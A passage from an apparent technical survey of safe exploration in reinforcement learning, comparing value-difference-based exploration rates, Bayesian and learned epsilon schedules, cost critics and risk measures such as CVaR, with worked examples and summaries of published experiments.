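The constant δ determines how far one update can move epsilon. Tokic suggests setting it to one divided by the number of actions in the state, because each update reflects only one action. The results below use four actions, a σ of 1 and a current epsilon of 0.1.

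| Change in the action value | f | New epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.191 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.322 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.325 |

Epsilon stays the same when f happens to equal it, which here takes a change of about 0.2.

The inverse sensitivity σ has the same units as the reward, so the designer has to match it to the reward scale, as with a softmax temperature. If σ is very low, even trivial changes in the value estimates push epsilon towards 1. If σ is very high, f stays near zero and epsilon shrinks by the same proportion at every visit, so VDBE becomes a decay schedule that depends only on the number of visits.

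### The bandit test

Tokic compared VDBE with epsilon-greedy and softmax on 2,000 random ten-armed bandit problems, with 1,000 plays on each. At their best settings, epsilon-greedy earned an average reward of 1.35 per play, softmax 1.38 and VDBE 1.42. The differences were much larger when each method used the worst setting in its range: epsilon-greedy and softmax both earned 0.00 on the final play, while VDBE earned 1.30.

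That robustness depends partly on the ranges tested. The range for epsilon went up to 1, where the agent always acts at random, and random play earns a reward of about zero on problems whose arms average zero. Sutton and Barto's purely greedy learner earned about 1 on similar problems, so if the range had stopped at 0.1, the worst result for epsilon-greedy would probably have been near 1 too. VDBE is hard to set badly on this task because even a σ that is far too high leaves a usable schedule. Epsilon then starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth on every play, so the agent makes about ten random plays before settling on the arm that looks best.

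A bandit problem also has only one state, so these results are no evidence for giving each state its own epsilon.

### A harmful surprise

In a bandit problem the worst surprise is a poor payout, but in other problems an action can cause damage. Suppose a state has four actions that the agent values about equally, and one of them causes damage worth 100 points. With a step size of 0.5, the first trial lowers that action's value by 50. If σ is 1, f is almost 1 and epsilon rises from 0.1 to 0.325. The agent now chooses at random on almost a third of its visits to this state, and the random draw still includes the action that caused the damage, so the probability of choosing that action rises from 0.025 to 0.081.

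If nothing else changes, epsilon shrinks by a quarter at each visit and returns to about 0.1 after four visits. Over those four visits, the agent has a 20% chance of repeating the harmful action, compared with 10% at a fixed epsilon of 0.1. Each repeat raises epsilon again. The second trial lowers the action's value by a further 25 points, the third by 12.5 and the fourth by 6.25. With σ at 1, each of these changes gives an f above 0.99.

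An unexpectedly bad outcome can be a reason to explore. If a floor that used to be safe gives way, the agent's estimates are out of date and it needs to find another route. It can search without stepping on the broken floor again, but an agent that chooses uniformly at random from all actions could still take that step.

The size of a value change is a poor indicator of danger for two further reasons. First, the formula uses the absolute change, so an unexpected gain of 50 points raises epsilon as much as an unexpected loss of 50. Second, the change is zero once the agent fully expects a harm. Next to a cliff that the agent knows well, epsilon is low only because the agent's value estimates have stopped changing. If the reward for a safe move there became erratic, epsilon would rise again, and so would the chance of the agent stepping off the edge.

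### Drawing the exploratory action by softmax

*Value-Difference Based Exploration* (Tokic and Palm, 2011) combined VDBE with softmax in a method called VDBE-Softmax. Value changes still determine how often the agent explores, but it draws the exploratory action from a softmax distribution instead of uniformly.

To avoid having to match the temperature to the reward scale, Tokic and Palm (2012), in *Gradient Algorithms for Exploration/Exploitation Trade-Offs*, rescale the action values to lie between −1 and 1 and fix the temperature at 1. They also use a slightly different formula for f,

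$$f = 1 - e^{-|\Delta Q|/\phi}$$

where φ is the inverse sensitivity. For small changes, this is about twice as large as the original f, and for large ones it is practically the same.

In the example of the harmful surprise, the rescaled values are 1, 1, 1 and −1. Softmax gives the harmful action 4.3% of the exploratory draws instead of 25%. Epsilon still rises to 0.325, but the overall probability of the harmful action is about 0.014, lower than the 0.025 before the accident.

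However, rescaling limits how far softmax can avoid a bad action. The best and worst rescaled values are always two apart, so in an exploratory draw the worst action is always about 13.5% as likely as the best one, whether it would lose 50 points or 50,000. With the values 10, 9 and 0 from the earlier example, softmax picks the bad action in 6.9% of exploratory draws, compared with 0.003% without rescaling. Rescaling also exaggerates trivial differences, because an action that is worst by a hundredth of a point still gets a value of −1.

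In *Robust Exploration/Exploitation Trade-Offs in Safety-Critical Applications* (2012), Tokic, Ertle and colleagues consider VDBE-Softmax better suited to safety-critical uses than epsilon-greedy or softmax. Tokic and Palm proposed the method and both worked on the paper, so this judgement is not independent.

### The household robot

*Action Selection Methods in a Robotic Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Cruz, Wüppen and colleagues, 2018) compared epsilon-greedy, softmax, VDBE and VDBE-Softmax on a task with more than one state, in which a simulated household robot cleans a table. A goblet stands on one half of the table. The robot has to clean both halves with a sponge, moving the goblet out of the way, and return to its home position with an empty hand. It has seven actions, and the shortest solution takes 15 steps. Success earns 1 and an ordinary step earns −0.01. Some mistakes, such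 as wiping the spot where the goblet stands, end the episode with a reward of −1. The highest possible total is 0.86.

Cruz and colleagues trained 20 agents for 1,000 episodes at each setting, with both Q-learning and SARSA. Epsilon-greedy, with epsilon fixed between 0.01 and 0.2, never averaged more than about 0.7 with Q-learning or 0.6 with SARSA. At good settings, softmax, VDBE and VDBE-Softmax all ended at or near 0.86. VDBE-Softmax was the fastest, taking about 280 episodes with Q-learning and 300 with SARSA, compared with about 350 for the other two.

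The paper reports rewards but not the number of failed episodes, which would matter to a homeowner. An average reward of 0.7 is 0.16 below the maximum, which could mean that the robot fails in one episode out of twelve or that it wastes sixteen moves in every episode.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from responding to learning errors. VDBE did well with SARSA only when σ was 1 or more, and 10 and 100 were among the best settings. Values in this task lie roughly between −1 and 1, so with the step size of 0.8 an update can change a value by about 1.6 at most. At a σ of 100, even that change gives an f of only 0.008, so epsilon shrinks by about a tenth at every visit, almost regardless of the learning error. A schedule that reduces epsilon based only on the number of visits might have done as well, but the comparison did not include one.

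A similar problem affects the finding that VDBE-Softmax did well at every σ from 0.001 to 100. Cruz and colleagues set its temperature to 0.001, which makes the agent about 22,000 times as likely to draw one action as another whose estimated value is 0.01 lower. Most exploratory draws therefore pick the greedy action, so it hardly matters how often σ makes the agent explore.

Plain VDBE had no such protection when σ was low. With a σ of 0.001, a change of 0.01 in a value estimate pushes f almost to 1. Random actions then changed the estimates, which kept epsilon high and led to more random actions. Cruz and colleagues found that this cycle made learning very slow or stopped it from converging, especially with SARSA, where the agent's random actions feed into the value estimates.

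### Noise that never goes away

Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *ε-BMC*, also found that VDBE was highly sensitive to σ, although Tokic had not found this in his bandit test. They tried seven values from 0.01 to 100. Low values worked better on two deterministic tasks, navigating a small grid and balancing a pole on a cart, while higher values worked better on a supply-chain problem with random customer demand.

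Random outcomes change the estimates even after the agent has learned all it can. The size of the change therefore reflects both epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment. Suppose an action's reward varies around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent uses a step size of 0.1 and a σ of 0.1. Once the estimate is correct on average, each update still changes it by about 0.08, and epsilon stays around 0.36 indefinitely. A higher σ would lower epsilon, but it would also make epsilon respond less to errors that more experience could correct.

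Hajar, Kalutarage and Al-Kadri (2022) warn in *A Robust Exploration Strategy in Reinforcement Learning Based on Temporal Difference Error* that oscillating TD errors can make an agent explore too much. Their method smooths the errors over time. When it explores, it samples an action by softmax over the signed, smoothed errors, so an action that has just turned out far worse than expected gets almost no weight. But as the agent comes to expect the harm, the error returns to zero, and the harmful action then gets the same weight as a harmless one with zero error. Hajar and colleagues tested the method only on ten-armed bandits, where it earned the highest average reward in the long run.

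### A Bayesian epsilon that never rises

The method that Gimelfarb and colleagues propose, ε-BMC (the letters stand for Bayesian model combination), cannot raise epsilon after a shock. It is based on Expected SARSA, whose learning target under epsilon-greedy is a mixture:

$$G = (1-\varepsilon)\,G^Q + \varepsilon\, G^U$$

Gimelfarb and colleagues use two competing models of the return. Both include the reward just received. The first adds the discounted value of the best action in the next state, as in Q-learning, and the second adds the discounted average value of all the actions there. Epsilon is the agent's degree of belief in the second model. After each step, the agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule, using an approximation that takes the same small amount of computation every time.

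If epsilon starts at 0.5 or below, it provably never increases. The proof relies on an unusual feature of the method, which uses the mixed target G itself as the "observation" in the Bayesian update. When epsilon is below 0.5, G always lies closer to the greedy model's prediction than to the other model's, so every step counts as evidence for acting greedily, whatever has just happened to the agent.

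In ε-BMC, experience affects only how quickly epsilon falls. It falls faster when the best action in the next state is worth much more than the average one, and more slowly when past returns have varied a lot. The difference between the best and the average action is how much value a random choice would lose according to the current estimates, and it is close to the quantity L(s) in Shani and colleagues' bound. ε-BMC therefore moves towards greedy behaviour faster when the estimated loss from random actions is larger.

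The experiments used a single epsilon for the whole problem, so the agent explored as much in dangerous states as in safe ones. Gimelfarb and colleagues describe a version with a separate epsilon for each state but leave testing it to future work. As with other fading schedules, the agent also becomes less able to adapt as epsilon shrinks.

Gimelfarb and colleagues ran each method 100 times on the grid, cart and supply-chain problems, comparing ε-BMC with VDBE and with fixed and decaying exploration rates. ε-BMC generally matched or beat the best of the other methods. VDBE learned slightly sooner on the tabular version of the grid problem, but did much worse on the supply chain. These scores come from test episodes in which the agent followed its greedy policy, so they exclude any losses from exploring during training.

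### Learning the exploration rate from reward

An agent can also learn from experience how much exploration pays. In their 2012 paper, Tokic and Palm treat the exploration parameter as something the agent chooses and gets rewarded for. At the start of each episode, the agent draws an epsilon from a bell curve with mean μ and keeps it until the episode ends. It then compares the episode's total reward ρ with a running average ρ̄ and shifts the mean by

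$$\Delta\mu = \alpha\,(\rho - \bar\rho)(\varepsilon - \mu)$$

where α is a small constant. Suppose the mean is 0.2, the agent draws 0.3, and the episode earns 10 points less than usual. With α at 0.01, the mean drops to 0.19. Had the episode earned 10 points more than usual, the mean would have risen to 0.21. A similar formula adjusts the width of the curve. The same procedure can tune a softmax temperature or the inverse sensitivity of VDBE-Softmax.

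This method responds to harm in the opposite way from VDBE. When an agent explores more than usual and damages itself, the low reward lowers the exploration rate. The signal is noisy, because an accident in an episode with less exploration than usual raises the rate. The agent also has to be harmed before it can respond. But over many episodes, the rate depends on the rewards and harm that exploration has produced.

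Tokic and Palm also describe a local variant that keeps a separate bell curve for each state and draws a new exploration rate from it at every step. It scores each draw by the updated value of the action the agent then took, so a high rate that leads to a bad action tends to reduce later exploration in that state.

They tested both variants on a cliff-walking grid that changes over time. It has one cliff cell for the first 200 episodes, then ten, and after episode 1,000 it has twenty, along with a new goal with a reward of 500. Steps and falls carry the same penalties as in the original grid. The reward at the first goal equals the total step penalty on the shortest route, so a purely greedy agent scores 0 per episode. A purely random agent scores −2,750.

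By episode 3,000, every method with a learned exploration parameter earned more than the greedy agent. When the agent drew one parameter per episode, VDBE-Softmax earned the most. The local variant became greedy too quickly and found the new goal less often. An agent that has learned not to explore near a cliff may also miss a new opportunity there.

The local variant did better in another task, where an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. One of the two exits gives a reward of 1,000 and the other gives none. For every exploration rule, the best results came from combining local adaptation with Q-learning. This task has no cliff, and the main drawback of exploring is the time it takes.

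### Choosing when to explore

The amount of exploration can also stay fixed while learning errors determine its timing. Captari, Sasso and Sabatelli (2024), in *VDSC*, use two signals. The first compares the value the agent predicted five steps earlier with the rewards it has collected since plus its current estimate. The paper defines this discrepancy as positive when results are worse than predicted, so exploration increases after worse results and decreases after better ones. The second signal is high in states the agent has rarely visited. Because video game screens seldom repeat exactly, the method counts visits to groups of similar screens.

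To turn a signal x into a probability, the agent first standardises it by subtracting its recent average and dividing by its recent standard deviation. It then computes

$$p = \min\left(1,\ \rho\,\frac{e^{x}}{\overline{e^{x}}}\right)$$

where the bar denotes a running average and ρ here is the target rate of exploration. The agent averages the probabilities from the two signals and takes a uniformly random action with the resulting probability. Suppose the target is 1% and both signals follow a bell curve. If the discrepancy is two standard deviations above its average while the novelty signal is at its average, the chance of exploring at that step is about 2.5%. At quieter moments it falls below 1%, so the overall rate stays close to the target.

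Captari and colleagues compared VDSC with epsilon-greedy, softmax and Noisy Nets, which adds learned random noise to the weights of the agent's neural network. VDSC had the highest scores on two difficult Atari games, Frostbite and Gravitar. Using both signals also worked better than using either alone. Each result comes from only three training runs per game. They also acknowledge that the discrepancy can be high simply because a state is unpredictable.

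In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving ice floes and has to avoid animals and the water. In 20 episodes that Captari and colleagues examined closely, the agent explored about 1% of the time overall, roughly as often as the epsilon-greedy agent, but it explored more towards the end of the episodes, when it was close to losing. They attribute this increase to the novelty signal, which rose as the agent got into unfamiliar situations, and see it as a search for better strategies. The increase also meant that the agent made more random moves when it was already in trouble.

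## Estimating the cost and risk of an action

Learning errors are a poor guide to how much harm an action can do. An agent can estimate the harm directly if the designer provides a cost signal, such as a 1 each time a robot touches an obstacle. The agent can then learn about costs much as it learns about rewards.

### Cost critics

A critic is a learned function that evaluates actions. A cost critic, or safety critic, estimates Q_C(s,a), the expected total future cost after taking action a in state s. The agent keeps it alongside the ordinary Q(s,a) and updates it with the cost C of each step:

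$$Q_C(S,A) \leftarrow Q_C(S,A) + \alpha\,[\,C + \gamma\, Q_C(S',A') - Q_C(S,A)\,]$$

This is SARSA's update with costs in place of rewards. The next action A' must come from the agent's policy. If the formula used the next action with the lowest estimated cost instead, the critic would estimate costs for an agent that acts only to avoid them.

The estimate also depends on whether the next action, A', can be exploratory. On the cliff-walking grid, a cost critic that takes A' from the greedy policy estimates that walking along the edge carries no risk of a fall, although an exploring agent sometimes falls there. The critic still assigns a high cost to the step off the edge, so an exploration rule can use the critic's estimate to avoid that step.

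*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) shows that the probability of failure is a special case of expected cost. Geibel and Wysotzki designate some states as error states, such as an explosion in a chemical plant, and end the episode there. The cost is 1 if the episode ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost equals the probability of failure. This works only without discounting, because with a discount factor of 0.9, a certain failure twenty steps away adds only 0.12 to the total cost. They prefer this measure to a large negative reward for failure, partly because such a reward doesn't show how likely failure is.

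A policy's expected cost can be within a limit even if most episodes exceed it. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two steps and a limit of 1.8 on the total cost. At each step the agent can move, which earns 1 and costs 1, or stay, which earns and costs nothing. The best policy with an expected cost of 1.8 moves with probability 0.9 at each step, so it exceeds the limit in 81% of episodes.

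### Risk measures for two actions

Suppose a steady action costs 1 every time, and a gamble costs 100 once in a hundred times and nothing otherwise. Their expected costs are equal, so telling them apart requires a measure that depends on the rest of the distribution. One is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Another is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

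$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile, the level that the cost stays at or below with probability u. The entropic risk measure gives large costs exponentially more weight:

$$\frac{1}{b}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{bC}\right]$$

The positive number b sets the degree of risk aversion. (Papers that apply the measure to rewards usually write β, and a negative β then means risk aversion.)

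| Measure | Steady action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a cost of 100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 99 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Entropic risk, b = 0.01 | 1 | 1.70 |
| Entropic risk, b = 0.1 | 1 | 54.0 |

The steady action is better here on every measure except expected cost, but by very different margins. The probability of failure also depends on the definition of failure. If any cost above 0.5 counts as failure, the steady action always fails, while the gamble fails only 1% of the time.

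Variance can be misleading without the mean, because an action that costs 100 every time has a variance of zero. Similarly, Geibel and Wysotzki found that in a grid with error states, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals.

For small b, the entropic measure is close to the mean plus b/2 times the variance. This approximation gives 5.95 for the gamble at b = 0.1, about a ninth of the true value. b has to match the scale of the costs, like a softmax temperature.

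Risks also don't add up over time the way expected costs do. A hundred steady actions cost 100 in total, and a hundred gambles cost 100 on average. The gambles' separate CVaRs for the worst 5% add up to 2,000, but the CVaR of their total is only about 345, because the bad outcomes rarely all happen together. The agent therefore needs the distribution of the total cost to know the risk of a whole episode.

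### Estimating the tail

A distributional critic learns this distribution, or an approximation of it, instead of just its mean. Yang built two versions into an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) evaluate them. The simpler version assumes that total cost follows a bell curve. It learns the mean and variance and computes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx Q_C + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_C}$$

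where V_C is the estimated variance, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. For the gamble, this gives 27.5 for the worst 1% of outcomes, whose true average is 100. For the worst 10%, it gives 18.5 when the true average is 10. The approximation can therefore err in either direction, but here it is far too low for the most extreme outcomes.

Yang's other version makes no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution. Its critic takes a fraction u as an extra input and estimates the u-quantile of the total cost. When u = 0.95, for example, training penalises an estimate that is too low 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. To get the CVaR for the worst 10% of outcomes, the agent averages the critic's estimates for several values of u between 0.9 and 1.

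In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 15, an agent trained only on expected cost averaged 14.3 per episode after training. The worst tenth of its episodes averaged 141.8 and so accounted for nearly all of the cost. Training the bell-curve version to keep the worst tenth within the limit reduced that tenth's average to 14.3, but the average reward fell from 0.27 to −0.43.

The bell-curve version failed on harder tasks. In one, a robot had to reach a series of goals among hazards while keeping the average cost of its worst half of episodes below 25. That average was 38.3 with the bell-curve critic and 22.6 with the quantile critic, although the quantile version earned less than half as much reward. The bell-curve agent had treated its policy as safe and stopped putting much weight on cost. The shape of the tail can't fully explain this failure, because the agent's average cost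 across all episodes was 37.2, which also exceeded the limit. A toy game that Yang designed gives better evidence that shape matters. Total costs in the game cluster around two separate values, and only the quantile critic kept the worst tenth within the limit.

An agent that updates the entropic measure directly from single samples gets a biased estimate, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. It can avoid the bias by learning the average of the exponential and taking the logarithm afterwards, but exponentials quickly become too large or too small to compute with. With β = 1, a return of 200 becomes about 10⁸⁷, which is too large for the number formats that neural networks normally use.

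Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, have the network output the logarithm instead, and they rescale and limit the size of each update. On a pole-balancing task, their critic led to an optimal policy at all four settings of β they tried, while a critic that learned the exponential itself did so at only one. They also report that their full method reliably learns risk-sensitive policies on simulated robot tasks.

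### Changing the goal or changing the exploration

An agent can use estimates of an action's cost and risk to decide which policy to aim for, or how to explore while learning it. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, similarly divide methods into those that modify the optimality criterion and those that modify the exploration process by using outside knowledge or a measure of risk.

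A risk-sensitive objective permanently changes the agent's behaviour. An agent that minimises the CVaR of the worst 5% would accept a certain cost of up to 20 to avoid the gamble, even after it has learned the exact odds and stopped exploring. A risk-neutral agent can also avoid the gamble while it explores, but once it has learned the expected costs, it has no reason to prefer the steady action.

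In Geibel and Wysotzki's 36-cell grid, the best policy depends on the objective. Eleven cells along two edges are error states, and moves go in the wrong direction 21% of the time. The agent earns 1 for reaching either of two goals, one of which is close to the error states. From two of the cells, the policy with the highest discounted reward has a probability of failure above the limit of 13%. The policy with the lowest risk heads for the more distant goal from some cells and stays within the limit from every cell. It earns about 4% less on average (0.442 compared with 0.46). Their algorithm starts from this cautious policy and gradually gives reward more weight, stopping before the risk from any cell exceeds the limit.

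A cautious objective doesn't guarantee cautious learning. Yang's agents aim for policies with a low CVaR, but they get a bonus for random behaviour during training, and Yang acknowledges that the method cannot ensure safe training. Conversely, cautious exploration doesn't change the objective, but the agent may learn a worse policy if it never tries some actions.

### Lack of data and randomness in the world

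A high estimated risk can reflect randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty) or a lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. More flips make the estimate of its bias more accurate but don't make the next flip more predictable. For a coin close to fair, the typical error in the estimated probability of heads is about 0.05 after 100 flips and 0.005 after 10,000.

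*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the distinction to danger. Exploration can remove the danger of a fixed obstacle, which lasts only until the agent knows where the obstacle is. But the gamble in the example above still has a 1% chance of losing 100 after the agent has learned its odds exactly, so exploring it further only exposes the agent to the same danger again.

The critics in Yang's method estimate the randomness of costs but not the epistemic uncertainty that comes from having little data. If an agent has tried the gamble twenty times without a loss, a quantile critic can estimate a cost of zero at every quantile. Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires something more, such as a Bayesian model of the environment or several critics trained on different samples, whose disagreement indicates where data is scarce.

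An exploration rule that adds the two kinds of uncertainty can treat noise as something to learn. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024) report in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration* that adding them leads to excessive risk-taking and unstable learning. They instead learn a distribution of returns whose parameters are uncertain, and report better results than other methods on tasks that combine exploration with risk.

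### Should uncertainty attract or repel?

Researchers disagree about how an agent should respond to its epistemic uncertainty, even when it can isolate that uncertainty. A simple rule scores each action by μ + kσ, where μ is the action's estimated value and σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. Suppose a familiar action has μ = 10 and σ = 0, and an unfamiliar one has μ = 8 and σ = 3. With k = 1, the unfamiliar action scores 11 and the agent tries it, while with k = −1 it scores 5 and the agent avoids it.

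Optimists choose a positive k, because the agent finds out whether an action is better by trying it. *Guided Policy Exploration for Markov Decision Processes using an Uncertainty-Based Value-of-Information Criterion* (Sledge, Emigh and Príncipe, 2018) describes several methods of this kind. One, by Kearns, Singh and Koller, keeps a list of states that the agent has visited often enough. In any other state, the agent takes the action it has tried least. The number of steps this method needs provably grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Sledge and colleagues' own method steers the agent towards places where it predicts the next state badly. They report that their method learned the game Crossy Road in far fewer episodes than random exploration did.

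Softmax selection is also connected to optimism. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) point out in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* that maximising reward plus entropy is a special case of the entropic objective with a positive β, which makes the objective risk-seeking.

Pessimists choose a negative k. The case for pessimism is strongest in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes. Because the agent can't collect new data, it can't discover that an estimate was too optimistic until it acts on the finished policy. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the same estimate of epistemic uncertainty to seek uncertainty during exploration and to avoid it in offline learning.

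The value of trying a risky action depends on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, and an untried action has a 10% chance of earning 2 points per step and a 90% chance of causing damage. If the damage is a one-time loss of 100 points, trying the action gains 0.1N − 90 points on average, where N is the number of steps remaining, so it is worthwhile if more than 900 steps remain. If the damage destroys the agent, trying the action earns 0.2N points on average, compared with N for not trying it, so it is never worthwhile.

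Optimism therefore assumes that a bad trial does limited harm and that the agent survives to use what it learns. In Crossy Road, for example, a collision only ends the game. Pessimism assumes that some mistakes are permanent, whereas a missed opportunity loses only some reward. It also needs a known action that is good enough to fall back on. If a patient's current treatment is failing, staying with it may be riskier than trying a new one. An agent that never tries an action also cannot reduce its uncertainty about it.

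An agent can be averse to risk and still value information. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that when the environment is unknown, the best policy must account for how much the agent expects to learn. In their framework, the shape of a utility function determines whether the agent seeks or avoids risk. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) minimises the risk of the worst outcomes, accounting for both what the agent doesn't know and randomness in the environment. Its example is a navigation system that has to avoid very bad journeys, even though traffic lights make travel times random no matter how well the system knows the roads.

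An agent with separate critics can also be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. It would then try an action that might yield a high reward only if a high estimate of its cost was acceptable.

### Learning a cost without paying it

Even with a cost critic, an agent without prior knowledge has to incur costs to learn them, and rare costs are the hardest to learn. After 100 tries of the gamble, the agent still has a 37% chance of never having lost anything. All the measures in the table would then be zero when computed from its experience, so the gamble would look better than the steady action. Yang concludes that an agent that learns from scratch cannot be kept safe during training. The alternatives to learning from scratch all give the agent knowledge from another source.

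Demonstrations by a person or an existing controller let the agent learn from their experience. But skilled drivers rarely leave the road, so recordings of their driving contain little information about what happens when they do. An agent that makes a small steering error can end up in a situation that no demonstration covers. A supervisor can help by taking over before the agent does something dangerous, which Yang compares to an adult watching over an infant, but this depends on the supervisor recognising the danger in time.

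An agent can also start with a policy that is safe but mediocre, and improve it gradually. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández tested this approach on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. Somebody has to supply the starting policy, and it may be safe only in the conditions it was designed for. A controller that hovers reliably in still air may crash in a storm. An agent that makes only small changes may also never find a much better policy that works very differently.

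Yang trains the starting policy instead, in a controlled environment where accidents are acceptable. This policy, called the guide, learns to explore widely at low cost before the agent is given its task. It then helps choose actions in the real task, and its influence fades as the new policy improves. The method requires a practice environment with the same dangers as the real one.

Agents most often practice in a simulator, because a simulated crash does no damage. Yang notes that many real problems lack an accurate enough simulator. Noorani and colleagues trained agents to balance a simulated pole of length 0.5 and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The ordinary agent did much worse when the length changed, while an agent trained on the entropic objective was less affected.

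They explain this with a mathematical equivalence. Maximising the entropic objective with a negative β is the same as preparing for the worst case among alternative models of the world,

$$\min_{\hat\rho}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho}[R] + \frac{1}{|\beta|}D_{KL}(\hat\rho,\rho)\right\}$$

where R is the total reward, ρ is the distribution of outcomes in the training model and ρ̂ is an alternative. The divergence D_KL grows as the alternative moves away from the training model, which makes far-fetched alternatives count for less. For the gamble, b = 0.01 amounts to planning as if the cost of 100 came up 2.7% of the time instead of 1%. With b = 0.1, it is 99.6% of the time.

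This protection does not cover dangers missing from the simulator. If the training model gives an event zero probability, any alternative model that allows the event has infinite divergence from the training model, so the worst case never includes the event, however risk-averse the agent is.

The agent can also infer the cost of an untried action from similar actions it has tried. Neural networks do this automatically. Gaussian-process methods also estimate the uncertainty of these inferences explicitly, and use the estimates to extend a set of states known to be safe. On the cliff grid, an agent that falls once from the edge path could infer that stepping down is just as dangerous in the other nine columns. But an agent that has often stepped down safely from the rows above could wrongly infer that stepping down from the edge path is also safe, and fall.

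## Rules that explore less where expected cost is higher

An agent that can estimate the cost of its actions can explore less where that cost is higher. The simplest way is to keep epsilon-greedy selection but give each state its own epsilon, set lower where a random action has a higher average cost.

### An equal-harm rule

The following rule is an illustration, not a published method. Let c(s) be the average cost of a random action in state s. If the agent explores with probability ε(s), exploration causes an expected harm of ε(s)c(s) per visit. To hold this harm at the same amount h in every state, the designer sets

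$$\varepsilon(s) = \min\left(\varepsilon_{\max},\ \frac{h}{c(s)}\right)$$

The cap ε_max matters in states where random actions cost almost nothing, because h/c(s) would otherwise exceed 1.

If h is 0.01, epsilon is 0.2 in a state where a random action has an average cost of 0.05, and 0.0004 in a state where the average cost is 25. With four actions in each state, exploration picks any given action about once in 20 visits to the first state and once in 10,000 visits to the second, so the agent learns most slowly in the states where its errors do the most damage.

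The rule would work well on the cliff-walking grid if the agent were given the average loss from a random move, which is 27.5 points in the middle of the edge path and 1 point one row higher. With h at 0.1 points, epsilon is about 0.0036 on the edge and 0.1 in the row above. An agent on the edge path would fall in about 1% of episodes, compared with 24% at a fixed epsilon of 0.1. It would lose about 1.3 points per episode to exploration, or 0.1 for each of 13 moves.

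A lower epsilon doesn't reduce the total cost of trying each action a given number of times, though. To try each of four actions ten times on average, the agent needs 40 random draws. At a cost of 25 per draw, the total is 1,000 at any exploration rate. An epsilon of 0.2 spreads this cost over 200 visits, and an epsilon of 0.0004 spreads it over 100,000. Spreading the harm out can still help, because it gives people time to repair damage or intervene, and the agent may learn about the danger from similar states in the meantime.

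A given amount of harm can also produce more accurate estimates if it isn't split equally between states. Suppose the agent visits the low-cost and high-cost states equally often, outcomes are equally noisy in both, and the designer wants the smallest total squared error in the estimated action values. The squared error of an estimate is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so the total for a fixed amount of harm is smallest when epsilon is proportional to 1/√c(s) instead of 1/c(s). With the same total harm as before, epsilon becomes about 0.017 in the low-cost state and 0.0008 in the high-cost one, and the total squared error is 46% lower. The low-cost state now gets 22 times as much exploration as the high-cost one, instead of 500 times.

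### Lowering the probability of one action

A state's actions can have an average cost of 25 because one costs 100 and the other three cost nothing. Lowering epsilon for the whole state then also reduces how often the agent tries the three harmless actions. The table compares this with lowering the probability of the costly action alone. It lists the probability that exploration picks each action on a visit to the state.

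| Rule | Each harmless action | Costly action | Expected harm per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed epsilon of 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Lower epsilon for the state | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Lower probability for the costly action | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

For the same expected harm, an agent that avoids only the costly action tries each harmless action 500 times as often as one that uses a single exploration rate for the whole state. But it has to know which action is costly. A single rate makes more sense if the agent knows only that a place, such as a crowded corridor, is dangerous, or if the controls are continuous and it can't list the actions.

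Softmax selection can lower the probability of a single action by subtracting a weighted cost from its value:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - w\,Q_C(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here Q_C(s,a) is the cost critic's estimate, and w is how much reward the designer would give up to avoid one unit of cost. An agent can also learn w from a limit on total cost. If the reward already includes a penalty for the same harm, this formula counts the harm twice.

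The temperature now determines how strongly both value and cost affect the choice, so a high temperature weakens the protection against costly actions. Suppose the best action has a value of 10 and two alternatives each have a value of 9, but one alternative has an expected cost of 5.

| Rule | Best action | Free alternative | Costly alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax, τ = 1 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
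| Cost-adjusted, w = 1, τ = 1 | 0.730 | 0.268 | 0.002 |
| Cost-adjusted, w = 1, τ = 10 | 0.408 | 0.369 | 0.224 |
| Separate cost term, κ = 1, τ = 10 | 0.523 | 0.474 | 0.003 |

At temperature 10, the agent takes the costly alternative on more than a fifth of its choices despite the cost term. The last row avoids this by keeping the cost outside the division:

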